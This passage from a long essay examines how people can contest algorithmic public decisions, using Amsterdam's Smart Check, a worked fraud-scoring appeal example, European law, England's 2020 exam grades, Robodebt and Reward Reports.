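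Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warn, in *Power to the People?* (2022), that powerful organisations can co-opt participation, but they describe better examples. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record phrases to help it build speech recognition for the language. The broadcaster belongs to the community, which kept control of the recordings and could decide what to use them for. Benefit claimants are in a much weaker position, because the office owns the program and they depend on the office for money. To have comparable influence over a system's purpose, they would need a legal right to block or delay it.

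### Whether AI development is the wrong place for democracy

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that wider participation is the right goal. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI takes a great deal of time and money, may duplicate the work of existing democratic institutions, and is a poor remedy for injustice. The remedy for a discriminatory welfare policy is a better policy, and a workshop with the program's designers may distract people from demanding one. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials that already make public decisions.

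The end of Smart Check partly supports Himmelreich. The Participation Council was specially consulted but failed to stop the project. An official answerable to the city council then stopped it, and the elected councillors confirmed his decision. Himmelreich can also point out that voters had not chosen the Participation Council. Giving 15 people a veto could let them block a program that most residents, or even most claimants, would prefer to the caseworkers' biased screening.

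But the elected councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, told the reporters that the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide. By then, the Participation Council had known about Smart Check for well over a year. Its members could tell the city things that the councillors did not know to ask about, which is the advantage Dewey claimed for the person who wears the shoe. Such participation supports elected institutions more than it duplicates them.

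Himmelreich's argument is harder to apply to chatbots, because a company can change its model's rules for users in many countries without asking any legislature. But a panel of 1,000 people that the company recruited is a poor substitute for a legislature and has no authority to consent for everyone else. The panel's findings would matter more if regulators could see them and require the company to respond.

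For public systems, a city could rely on elected institutions, as Himmelreich prefers, and still use what affected people know. It could send their formal advice to the elected council before any trial on real applicants, and forbid the trial until councillors had voted on it. In Amsterdam, councillors would then have received the March 2022 advice about a year before they actually learned of the pilot, when they could still decide whether the city should build such a program at all.

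## Contesting values while a system is in use

Amsterdam's councillors could have rejected Smart Check in a single vote. Once a program is running, objections mostly reach its operators one at a time, from people it has already affected. The officials who hear these objections usually ask only whether the office handled the case correctly, even when the objector thinks the rule itself is wrong.

### Appeals as part of the design

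"Contestability by design" is the idea that developers should plan from the start for people to challenge a system. Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who worked on software that assesses psychotherapy sessions, presented an early version in 2017. They argued that such models will always make some mistakes, so people need to be able to challenge a prediction before anyone acts on it.

Marco Almada applied the idea to the law on automated decisions. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), he argued that people can protect their rights only if developers treat the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage. At a minimum, according to the passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), both users and third parties should be able to get a human to intervene. Including third parties is sensible because a claimant who is afraid of the office may want a charity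 to act for her. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020), Sarra argues that the claimant must be able to dispute the substance of the decision and have someone answer her argument, which goes further than human intervention or a general statement of opposition.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues combined these ideas in a framework of five features for systems and six practices for developers. The features are limits on what the system can do unaided, controls for overriding it, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the whole system. The practices are to anticipate harms before starting, let the people affected argue about how the system represents them, check its quality during development, keep checking after launch, train its users, and accept outside oversight. The checks after launch matter most here, because Alfrink and colleagues treat appeals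 as feedback on the whole decision process as well as requests about single cases.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework and that practitioners lacked examples of how to apply it. The researchers made a video of an imaginary city vehicle whose camera system residents could challenge, and discussed it with 17 civil servants who worked with AI. The civil servants worried about who would speak for residents, how challenges would fit in with existing democratic bodies, and whether cities had the staff to respond. Their answers identify obstacles but don't show whether contestable systems treat people better.

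Many people who call for contestability mean something narrower than contesting a system's values. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that most treated contestation as an appeal after a decision, much like an appeal against a human official's decision.

### One appeal, step by step

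Suppose the invented benefit office's program estimates the probability that each claimant is committing fraud, and the strict threshold is 10 per cent. It gives an honest fruit picker a score of 14 per cent, largely because of a six-week gap between her payslips. A full appeal would have six steps:

1. **Notice.** The office tells her that a program selected her for investigation and that she can appeal. It might delay the letter briefly if a real fraudster could use the warning to destroy evidence.
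2. **Reasons.** The letter lists the data the program used, gives her score and the threshold, and says why the office thinks the threshold is reasonable.
3. **Filing.** She can appeal by telephone, in writing or through a representative, at no cost, and her payments continue in the meantime.
4. **Independent review.** Someone who did not work on her case examines the file and hears her account of how the farm pays its workers.
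5. **Remedy.** The reviewer ends the investigation, removes the flag from her record so that it cannot raise her score next year, and compensates her for any loss.
6. **A change to the rule.** The reviewer reports the problem to the managers who control the program. They have to decide whether to treat seasonal wages differently or move the threshold, and give their reasons.

The office could stop after the remedy and still say, truthfully, that it has a working appeals procedure.

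The quality of the review depends on the reviewer. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends looking at a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence to judge whether they really take part in an automated decision. An appeals officer needs the same qualities. An officer with five minutes per case and no access to the farm's pay records will probably just repeat the program's decision. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) warns that human oversight can even make things worse for the people affected unless someone keeps checking that it works.

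### Recourse, explanation and justification

Instead of appealing, the fruit picker could accept the rule and ask what she would have to change to avoid a flag next year. Computer scientists call this recourse. The office might advise her to ask the farm for monthly pay. Contestation, by contrast, begins from the claim that the decision is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat recourse and contestation as counterparts and note that research on recourse is far more developed.

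Recourse makes sense for loans. A rejected borrower who pays off her other debts becomes more likely to repay a new one, so the facts about her change along with the decision. But the fruit picker has committed no fraud, and an office that offers innocent people only recourse is asking them to adapt to its mistakes. If the farm agrees to pay her monthly, her score will fall although she is no more honest than before, and workers whose employers refuse will remain under suspicion.

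To contest the decision, she needs a reason she can argue with. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer (2021) therefore require an organisation to justify its decisions as well as explain them. An explanation describes how a system reached its result, for example that a gap between payslips raised her score. A justification uses a norm outside the system, such as a legal duty to check for undeclared income, to show that the result is acceptable. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, agree that people need transparency about the rationale for a decision, as well as about the system, to contest it. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that being able to contest a decision depends more on understanding why it is correct than on openness about how the algorithm works.

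That standard is awkward for a fraud detector, because it flagged the fruit picker wrongly. *Transparency as design publicity* says an organisation can justify using predictions that are often wrong, since perfect information does not exist and collecting more may be too costly or morally unacceptable, but acknowledges that this leaves individual decisions incompletely justified. The office can tell the fruit picker only that people with records like hers commit fraud often enough to be worth investigating, and the threshold determines what counts as "often enough". To justify flagging her, the office must therefore defend a value commitment, which she can dispute.

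Henin and Le Métayer also designed a tool, Algocate, which generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the approach conceptually sound but hard to put into practice, because someone has to write out all the relevant norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength. In the benefit office, someone would have to specify how far catching fraud outweighs sparing innocent people. Algocate could then check whether a flag followed from the office's priorities, but claimants who reject those priorities would need another way to challenge them.

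### What it takes to overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They distinguish two ways the office might be wrong about the fruit picker. She may be innocent even though the evidence, correctly interpreted, puts her above 10 per cent. Or a correct interpretation may put her below 10 per cent, in which case the program's estimate is wrong.

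Their main result is that popular methods of explaining a program's decisions cannot establish either kind of mistake. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a small change that would have altered the outcome. The fruit picker might learn that the program would not have flagged her if the gap had been five weeks instead of six. She may fairly think that two such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, the program made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been its failure to flag the person with the five-week gap.

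LIME and Anchors have a similar weakness. LIME approximates the program's behaviour around one case with a simple formula, which might show that a higher income raises a claimant's score when she would expect the opposite. Anchors looks for a few facts that are nearly always enough to produce the same decision in similar cases. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the claimant's intuition is correct, a conflict between it and one of these explanations shows only that the program makes a mistake somewhere among cases like hers. Most programs make such mistakes, so the conflict is a reason to look more closely but not to reverse the decision.

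They identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal:

- **Incorrect data.** If the file contains another woman's wages, correcting them may bring the score below 10 per cent. To find such mistakes, claimants need to see their data and test how the program responds to different entries.
- **Evidence the program ignored.** The farm might confirm that it always pays six weeks in arrears. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more evidence into account cannot increase the expected number of mistakes, provided that the predictions make the best possible use of it.
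- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people.

Suppose the office trains 20 such models, and 12 flag the fruit picker while eight do not. If the evidence puts her above 10 per cent, eight models are wrong about her, and otherwise 12 are. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

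This is useful information that an ordinary explanation would not give her, but it is weaker evidence than a wrong entry in her file. The minimum chance of error calculated this way cannot exceed 50 per cent, so by itself it cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Agreement among the models does not show that they are right either, since all 20 may have been trained on the same biased records. Disagreement is a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically.

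Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out challenges to the decision maker's norms. Their proofs take the threshold as given, although they recognise that choosing one is an ethical decision. Among people who score exactly 10 per cent, nine are innocent for each one who is fraudulent, so investigating them is worthwhile only if *v*, the value of finding one more fraud, is at least 9. A claimant who puts *v* at 4 would set the threshold at 20 per cent. None of the three kinds of evidence would help her, because she and the office agree about the facts. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want accurate decisions, and leave open who should provide the evidence or mediate when their interests conflict.

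### From one flag to the threshold

When the fruit picker wins her appeal, the reviewer corrects only her flag. The program will apply the same 10 per cent threshold to the next claimant, and if next year's claimants are similar, it will again flag about 380 innocent people. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, individual rulings against the government likewise left the scheme unchanged.

Contesting the rule is easier for a group. Schmude and colleagues interviewed experts about what they would advise both a person affected by the French welfare program and the agency running it. They used the answers to distinguish individual from collective action, and courts from other channels. They also separated descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of why its use is right. These distinctions help show what an individual appeal leaves out. Because the study records expert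 advice, it does not show which route works best for claimants.

Before people can contest a system together, they have to find each other. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, originally had no way to share information about the people who commissioned the work. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how a separate site, Turkopticon, let workers expose bad behaviour by commissioners and act together to get better jobs. Benefit claimants are similarly isolated, because each receives her own letter and many would rather not tell their neighbours that the benefits office suspects them.

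The office could help by publishing anonymous summaries of appeals. Suppose 40 appeals succeed in a year, and 30 of them come from people with irregular wages, who make up only about a fifth of honest claimants. No single appellant could have seen this pattern. It might mean that the program misreads late payslips, which engineers could fix without changing the threshold. The summaries should also include failed appeals. A claimant whose data are accurate and who objects only to the threshold will probably lose, so publishing only successful appeals would leave out most of the challenges to values.

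Organisations also need standing, meaning the right to bring a challenge themselves. A claimants' union could then contest the threshold without first finding someone whose file contains an error, and could continue if the office settled with one claimant to avoid a ruling. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, challenged the French family benefits agency's risk-scoring program as a whole, asking the country's highest administrative court to stop the agency from using it.

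Finally, somebody must have a duty to review the rule. The law could require the office to reconsider its threshold whenever 50 people object to it within a year, whether or not their own appeals succeed, and to publish a reasoned reply within three months. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly calls for impartial review with published timelines and remedies that correct rules as well as outcomes. If the office puts *v* at 9, it would have to say so and explain why. It could keep the threshold, but the objectors could take its public answer to the press or their elected representatives.

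This arrangement has its own bias. People under investigation have a strong reason to object to a strict threshold, while those who gain from fraud prevention hardly notice the benefit and will seldom write in. A review that heard only from appellants might therefore set *v* too low. The office should also invite other citizens to the review, but it should not dismiss the appellants' objections just because they have an interest in the outcome, since they know from experience what an investigation is like.

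### The right to contest in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision depends on a contract or on the person's consent, Article 22(3) expressly gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefit office would more often rely on a law that authorises its program, and that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

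Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So Article 22 may still apply to an office even if an official approves every flag. The office might argue that opening an investigation does not affect the claimant significantly enough, but this would be less convincing if it stopped the claimant's payments during the investigation.

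In 2025 the court ruled on an Austrian woman's complaint against Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, cannot show that a decision was wrong. They also argue that the GDPR can support broader rights, such as testing a program with different data and learning how far equally good models disagree. The court has not adopted that interpretation.

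The AI Act adds two rights. Article 85 allows any person or organisation to complain to a supervisory authority about a breach of the Act, so a claimants' union could complain about a whole program. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or a remedy. Article 86 allows a person seriously affected by a decision to ask for a clear explanation of its main elements and of the part a high-risk system played in it, but does not give her a right to have the decision changed.

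Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, but the two articles are in a different chapter, so their start date does not appear to have moved. However, Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the postponement seems to include the rules for classifying them. A claimant may therefore find it hard to enforce her right to an explanation before December 2027.

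Users of online platforms have a more complete appeals procedure under the Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires most platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision such as removing a post or suspending an account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform cannot leave them entirely to software. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent certified body, but the platform does not have to follow that body's decision.

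These appeals mostly check whether a decision followed the law and the platform's own terms. Someone who thinks the terms are too strict has weaker grounds for appeal, although the Act also requires platforms to have regard to fundamental rights when applying their terms. Abiri similarly argues that Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews some of the company's decisions, can make Meta's use of its power over public speech less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's having that power.

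### What reversal rates leave out

The European Commission reported in 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and the platforms had reversed about 30 per cent of them. Independent bodies handled far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found against the platform in 52 per cent of those they closed.

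These figures show that appeals can help the people who make them, but not how often platforms make mistakes, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Users who know they broke a rule may not appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. But many people with good grounds for an appeal may not make one either. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply.

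American health insurance shows that few people may use an appeals process even when appeals often succeed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2026 that private Medicare Advantage plans wholly or partly refused about 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed about 81 per cent of those appealed, or roughly 380,000. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The figures combine decisions by staff and by software, so they don't measure AI decisions separately.

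A reversal rate also says little about whether appeals influence the rules. Two invented offices that begin with the same program illustrate the problem:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged this year | 380 | 380 |
| Appeals by these people | 50 | 50 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 10 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 20% |
| Change to the rule after the appeals | None | Higher threshold |
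| Innocent people flagged next year | 380 | 200 |

The first office gave 340 innocent claimants no relief this year and will flag just as many people next year, yet it looks far more responsive if one compares only the reversal rates. The second office rejected most appeals because the appellants' data were accurate, then took their objections to the threshold seriously and raised it. The new threshold will spare 180 innocent people an investigation next year, none of whom will appear in the appeal statistics. It will probably also miss some frauds, so whether the second office made the better decision still depends on *v*.

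To measure how objections influence its rules, an office would have to record how many challenged a rule, who considered them, what reasons it gave in reply and what it changed. It should also report how many people benefited without appealing, for example because it reopened similar cases. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures on complaints and reversals, but a platform can report millions of corrected decisions without disclosing whether a complaint ever led it to change a rule.

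## Changing or withdrawing a system after it has done harm

An institution that changes a rule after complaints may have realized the rule was wrong, or it may only have given in. Dewey would hope that it had learned something, while Mouffe would expect that it had yielded to pressure. The forestry groups that relaxed their firewood bans could have done so for either reason.

When an institution changes or withdraws a harmful system, its later conduct helps to show whether it has revised its values or only given in to pressure. An institution that has revised its values should apply the new judgment to people who never complained and keep to it once the protests stop, while one that has only given in is more likely to satisfy the loudest objectors and return to its old priorities later.

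### Exam grades in England

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of COVID-19. Ministers told Parliament that pupils would receive calculated grades, and that the overall pattern of grades would be similar to that of other years. The exam regulator, Ofqual, explained its method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

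Teachers estimated each pupil's grade in each subject and ranked the pupils. Their estimates were generally optimistic. Using them for A levels, the exams that decide most university places, would have raised the share of top grades (A*) from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent. Ofqual therefore used an algorithm to predict how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, based on the school's past results and adjusted for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. Pupils then received these grades in the order of their teachers' ranking.

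Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils:

| Grade | Teachers' estimates | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 4 |

Only the top two pupils in the ranking keep their As. The next three drop from A to B, five others drop from B to C, and three drop from C to D. The pupil ranked third gets a B however good her work was, because the prediction allows for only two As.

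Eleven of the 20 pupils lose a grade, which can be enough to lose them a university place, but none loses more than one. Ofqual could therefore report that 96.4 per cent of calculated grades were within one grade of the teachers' estimates, but *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades.

The value choice was between stable standards and a pupil's claim to a grade based on her own work. Ofqual had good reason to want stable standards, since universities and employers compare people from different years. It also wanted to be fair within the year, and some schools had estimated grades more optimistically than others, so using the estimates unchanged would have rewarded pupils for having generous teachers. But the pupil ranked third could accept all this and still object to losing an A because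 of how earlier pupils at her school had done, and making the prediction more accurate would not have resolved her objection.

Critics also said that the algorithm favoured private schools. Ofqual found no evidence of bias, and its *Annex Q* (2020) reports similar overall adjustments for richer and poorer pupils. Both sides may have been partly right, because they were comparing different things. For very small groups of pupils, the algorithm gave more weight to teachers' optimistic estimates. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so they could gain from this even if the averages for richer and poorer pupils were close.

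### The reversal

Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) had warned schools in July that many pupils would have at least one grade adjusted. Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Many protested, and some threatened legal action. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". On 17 August, the regulator announced that every pupil would receive the higher of the teachers' estimate and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020) records. Senior officials resigned, and Parliament held an inquiry.

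The algorithm had lowered grades roughly as Ofqual intended, and nobody discovered a malfunction in those four days. Officials learned how strongly people objected once particular pupils had lost their university places. A Deweyan can call this a failed test, because the judgment that stable standards were worth the harm to some pupils included a prediction that people would still think so after seeing who was harmed. An agonist can answer that the government had simply found out how many people opposed it.

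The new rule helped every pupil whose grade the algorithm had lowered, including those who had not complained. This is consistent with a change of mind, but a general rule was also the quickest way to end the protests. The rule brought back the unfairness that Ofqual had tried to prevent, because pupils whose teachers graded cautiously now lost out to those whose teachers graded generously.

Ofqual kept its commitment to stable standards. Once pupils were sitting exams again, it brought national grades back towards their pre-pandemic level in 2022 and 2023. The lasting lesson seems to have been only that a regulator should not keep standards stable by giving pupils grades they had no chance to earn or lose in an exam. This was a fairly small but real change in how Ofqual weighed the two values.

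### Debts calculated from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used annual income figures from the tax office to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income.

Robodebt's method, income averaging, spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each. If the rules reduce benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 for each fortnight she was on benefits. The office demands A$2,600 from her, although she owes nothing. She will struggle to prove this unless she can find her old payslips.

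Such mistakes were easy to foresee. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes departmental data in which almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income. Yet the original measure covered 866,857 possible overpayments, according to extracts that Self-Employed Australia published from the official inquiry.

Officials had also raised a legal doubt before the scheme started. In February 2015 the minister Scott Morrison signed a document that mentioned a possible need for new legislation, Law Society Journal reports. The proposal that later went to Cabinet mentioned neither this nor income averaging. The inquiry found the proposal misleading.

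### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop the scheme

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. From 2016 its members repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging, as a minister told Parliament in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. They criticized the method itself as well as correcting individual debts.

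The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found several reasons why tribunal rulings against the scheme had so little effect. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, accepted that it had lost each case but "felt free to reject the reasoning", as the Commission put it (quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*). It kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so people who won their appeals could not learn about the others who had won.

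By not appealing to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public, the government avoided publicity. It also had little to lose from individual defeats. If each had cost it A$2,600, like the student's, 400 defeats would have come to about A$1 million, a small sum for a scheme of this size.

The rulings also did not reliably reach the people who should have acted on them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Once the scheme's unlawfulness became obvious, ministers' response was "to double down" and to attack complainants in the media, the Commission wrote in a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026).

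The government relied solely on averaging until late 2019, when a Federal Court case established that this was unlawful. The tribunal had helped the people who appealed, but it could not change the rule. The Commission recommended that officials identify important rulings and send them to senior staff, and that the new tribunal publish them. It also wanted a clear route to review for everyone affected by an automated decision, and a body with power to audit such systems.

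The ministers who ran Robodebt did not revise their values in response to dissent. A new Australian government set up the Commission after the 2022 election, and its *Government Response* accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. An experimentalist can point out that democracies often learn by replacing the people who refuse to learn, which is the role Anderson gave elections. But the new ministers had been opponents of the old ones, so an agonist can equally describe the change as a victory for one side.

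It is also unclear how much the Australian state has learned. An official summary of the report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, warns that preventing another Robodebt will depend on the will of the government of the day. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated decisions.

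### How organisations respond to objections

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns across many such disputes. They found 87 possible cases in a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and news reports. They kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when they learned nothing new from further ones. This left 43, including the English exam grades but not Robodebt.

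In their coding, public-interest groups took part in 31 of the 43 disputes and affected individuals in more than half. Workers' groups, professional bodies and regulators also contested systems. Affected individuals acted without any of these allies in only two cases.

Objectors challenged a system's individual outputs in 15 cases and the organisation's practices, such as secrecy or poor oversight, in 30. Many also objected to a system's design or to using AI for the task at all. An appeals office that reviews only outputs could not have addressed most of these objections.

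Pi and colleagues found that organisations usually resisted, in six ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people got more home care, while nearly half faced large cuts |
| Limiting who can object, or where | The face recognition company Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
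| Defending the algorithm | Johnson called the English exam results "robust" |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or later | Arkansas made exceptions for people who sued but resisted a wider audit |

The most common response was to defend the algorithm, which happened in nearly half of the cases. The last row most closely resembles Robodebt, where the department dropped individual debts but kept the method.

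The Idaho case shows that winning in court may not be enough to get a harmful system replaced. Disabled residents sued in 2012 over cuts to their care budgets. When the state refused to reveal its formula, they argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017 that required a new system. In March 2025 a court found the state health department in contempt for its delays, and the state had still not finished the new system by 2026.

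### Reward Reports

If the Idaho settlement had required a public record of each promised change and its deadline, the residents could at least have followed the delays. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes something similar for systems that keep learning after release. A Reward Report describes what the system optimises and why, and what would make its operators reconsider. An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the reports as documents for stakeholders to discuss before deployment. The later paper adds regular updates and a log of changes.

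The updates matter because a system can alter the data it learns from. Suppose the invented benefit office retrains its program every year on the results of its investigations. If the program mostly flags seasonal workers, investigators will mostly find fraud among seasonal workers, and next year's data will seem to justify flagging them. Gilbert and colleagues describe the same problem in policing, where software sends patrols to places that already have many recorded arrests.

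A report has six sections. For the fraud program, they might contain:

| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The fraud team runs the program and has used the strict threshold since January. Contact details follow |
| Optimisation intent | The office accepts investigating 260 more innocent people to find 40 more frauds, so it puts *v* at 6.5 or more |
| Institutional interface | Claimants can appeal against a flag or object to the threshold. Their families and landlords are also affected |
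| Implementation | The program uses gaps between payslips. Engineers retrain it every year |
| Evaluation | It flags 500 people, of whom 120 are committing fraud. The office also counts evictions |
| System maintenance | The office reviews the threshold yearly, or sooner if 50 people object to it, five innocent claimants lose their homes or a tribunal rejects the method |

The change log would be part of maintenance. An entry might record that 64 people objected, that the office moved to the lenient threshold, and that it expects to miss 40 more frauds as a result. A year later, anyone could check whether the prediction was right and ask whether the office still thought the tradeoff worthwhile. This is close to Dewey's idea of a test, because the office would have written down its value judgment and its prediction before seeing the results.

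There is little evidence that operators use these reports this way. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the example reports themselves, with help from Meta's team on the one for its chatbot, BlenderBot 3. The others cover a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic system. None of the examples describes affected people using a report to get a system changed.

A report would also depend on the operator's honesty. The trigger about tribunal rulings would have applied to Robodebt as early as 2016, but a department that ignored the rulings could have ignored the trigger too. The trigger would work better if the law let claimants or a regulator enforce it.

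### When objections led to change

The exam protest succeeded quickly because it had advantages that Robodebt's early critics lacked. Pupils across England received their grades on the same day and could see at once that many others had the same complaint, whereas Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people who mostly did not know each other. The UK government also had replacement grades ready, because teachers had already submitted their estimates. Giving up averaging in Robodebt would have meant more checks by staff and less money recovered.

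Pi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four cases they highlight as resolved within a year, including the exam grades. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation could easily adopt an alternative. Public pressure then made it hard to delay. Where the organisation had more to lose, publicity was often not enough, and objectors needed someone who could compel a change. In Australia the Federal Court could do this, but in Idaho a court has struggled to.

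These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The exam case had nearly all of them and Robodebt had almost none until 2019, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered most. Smart Check fits them poorly, since Amsterdam stopped that program after its own pilot, without mass protests or a court order. The larger study relies on public sources, so it probably misses disputes that organisations settled quietly or objectors abandoned early. It also identified causes after the outcome of each case was known. A stronger test would record the conditions when an objection is first made, include quiet cases as well as famous ones, and track which objections succeed.
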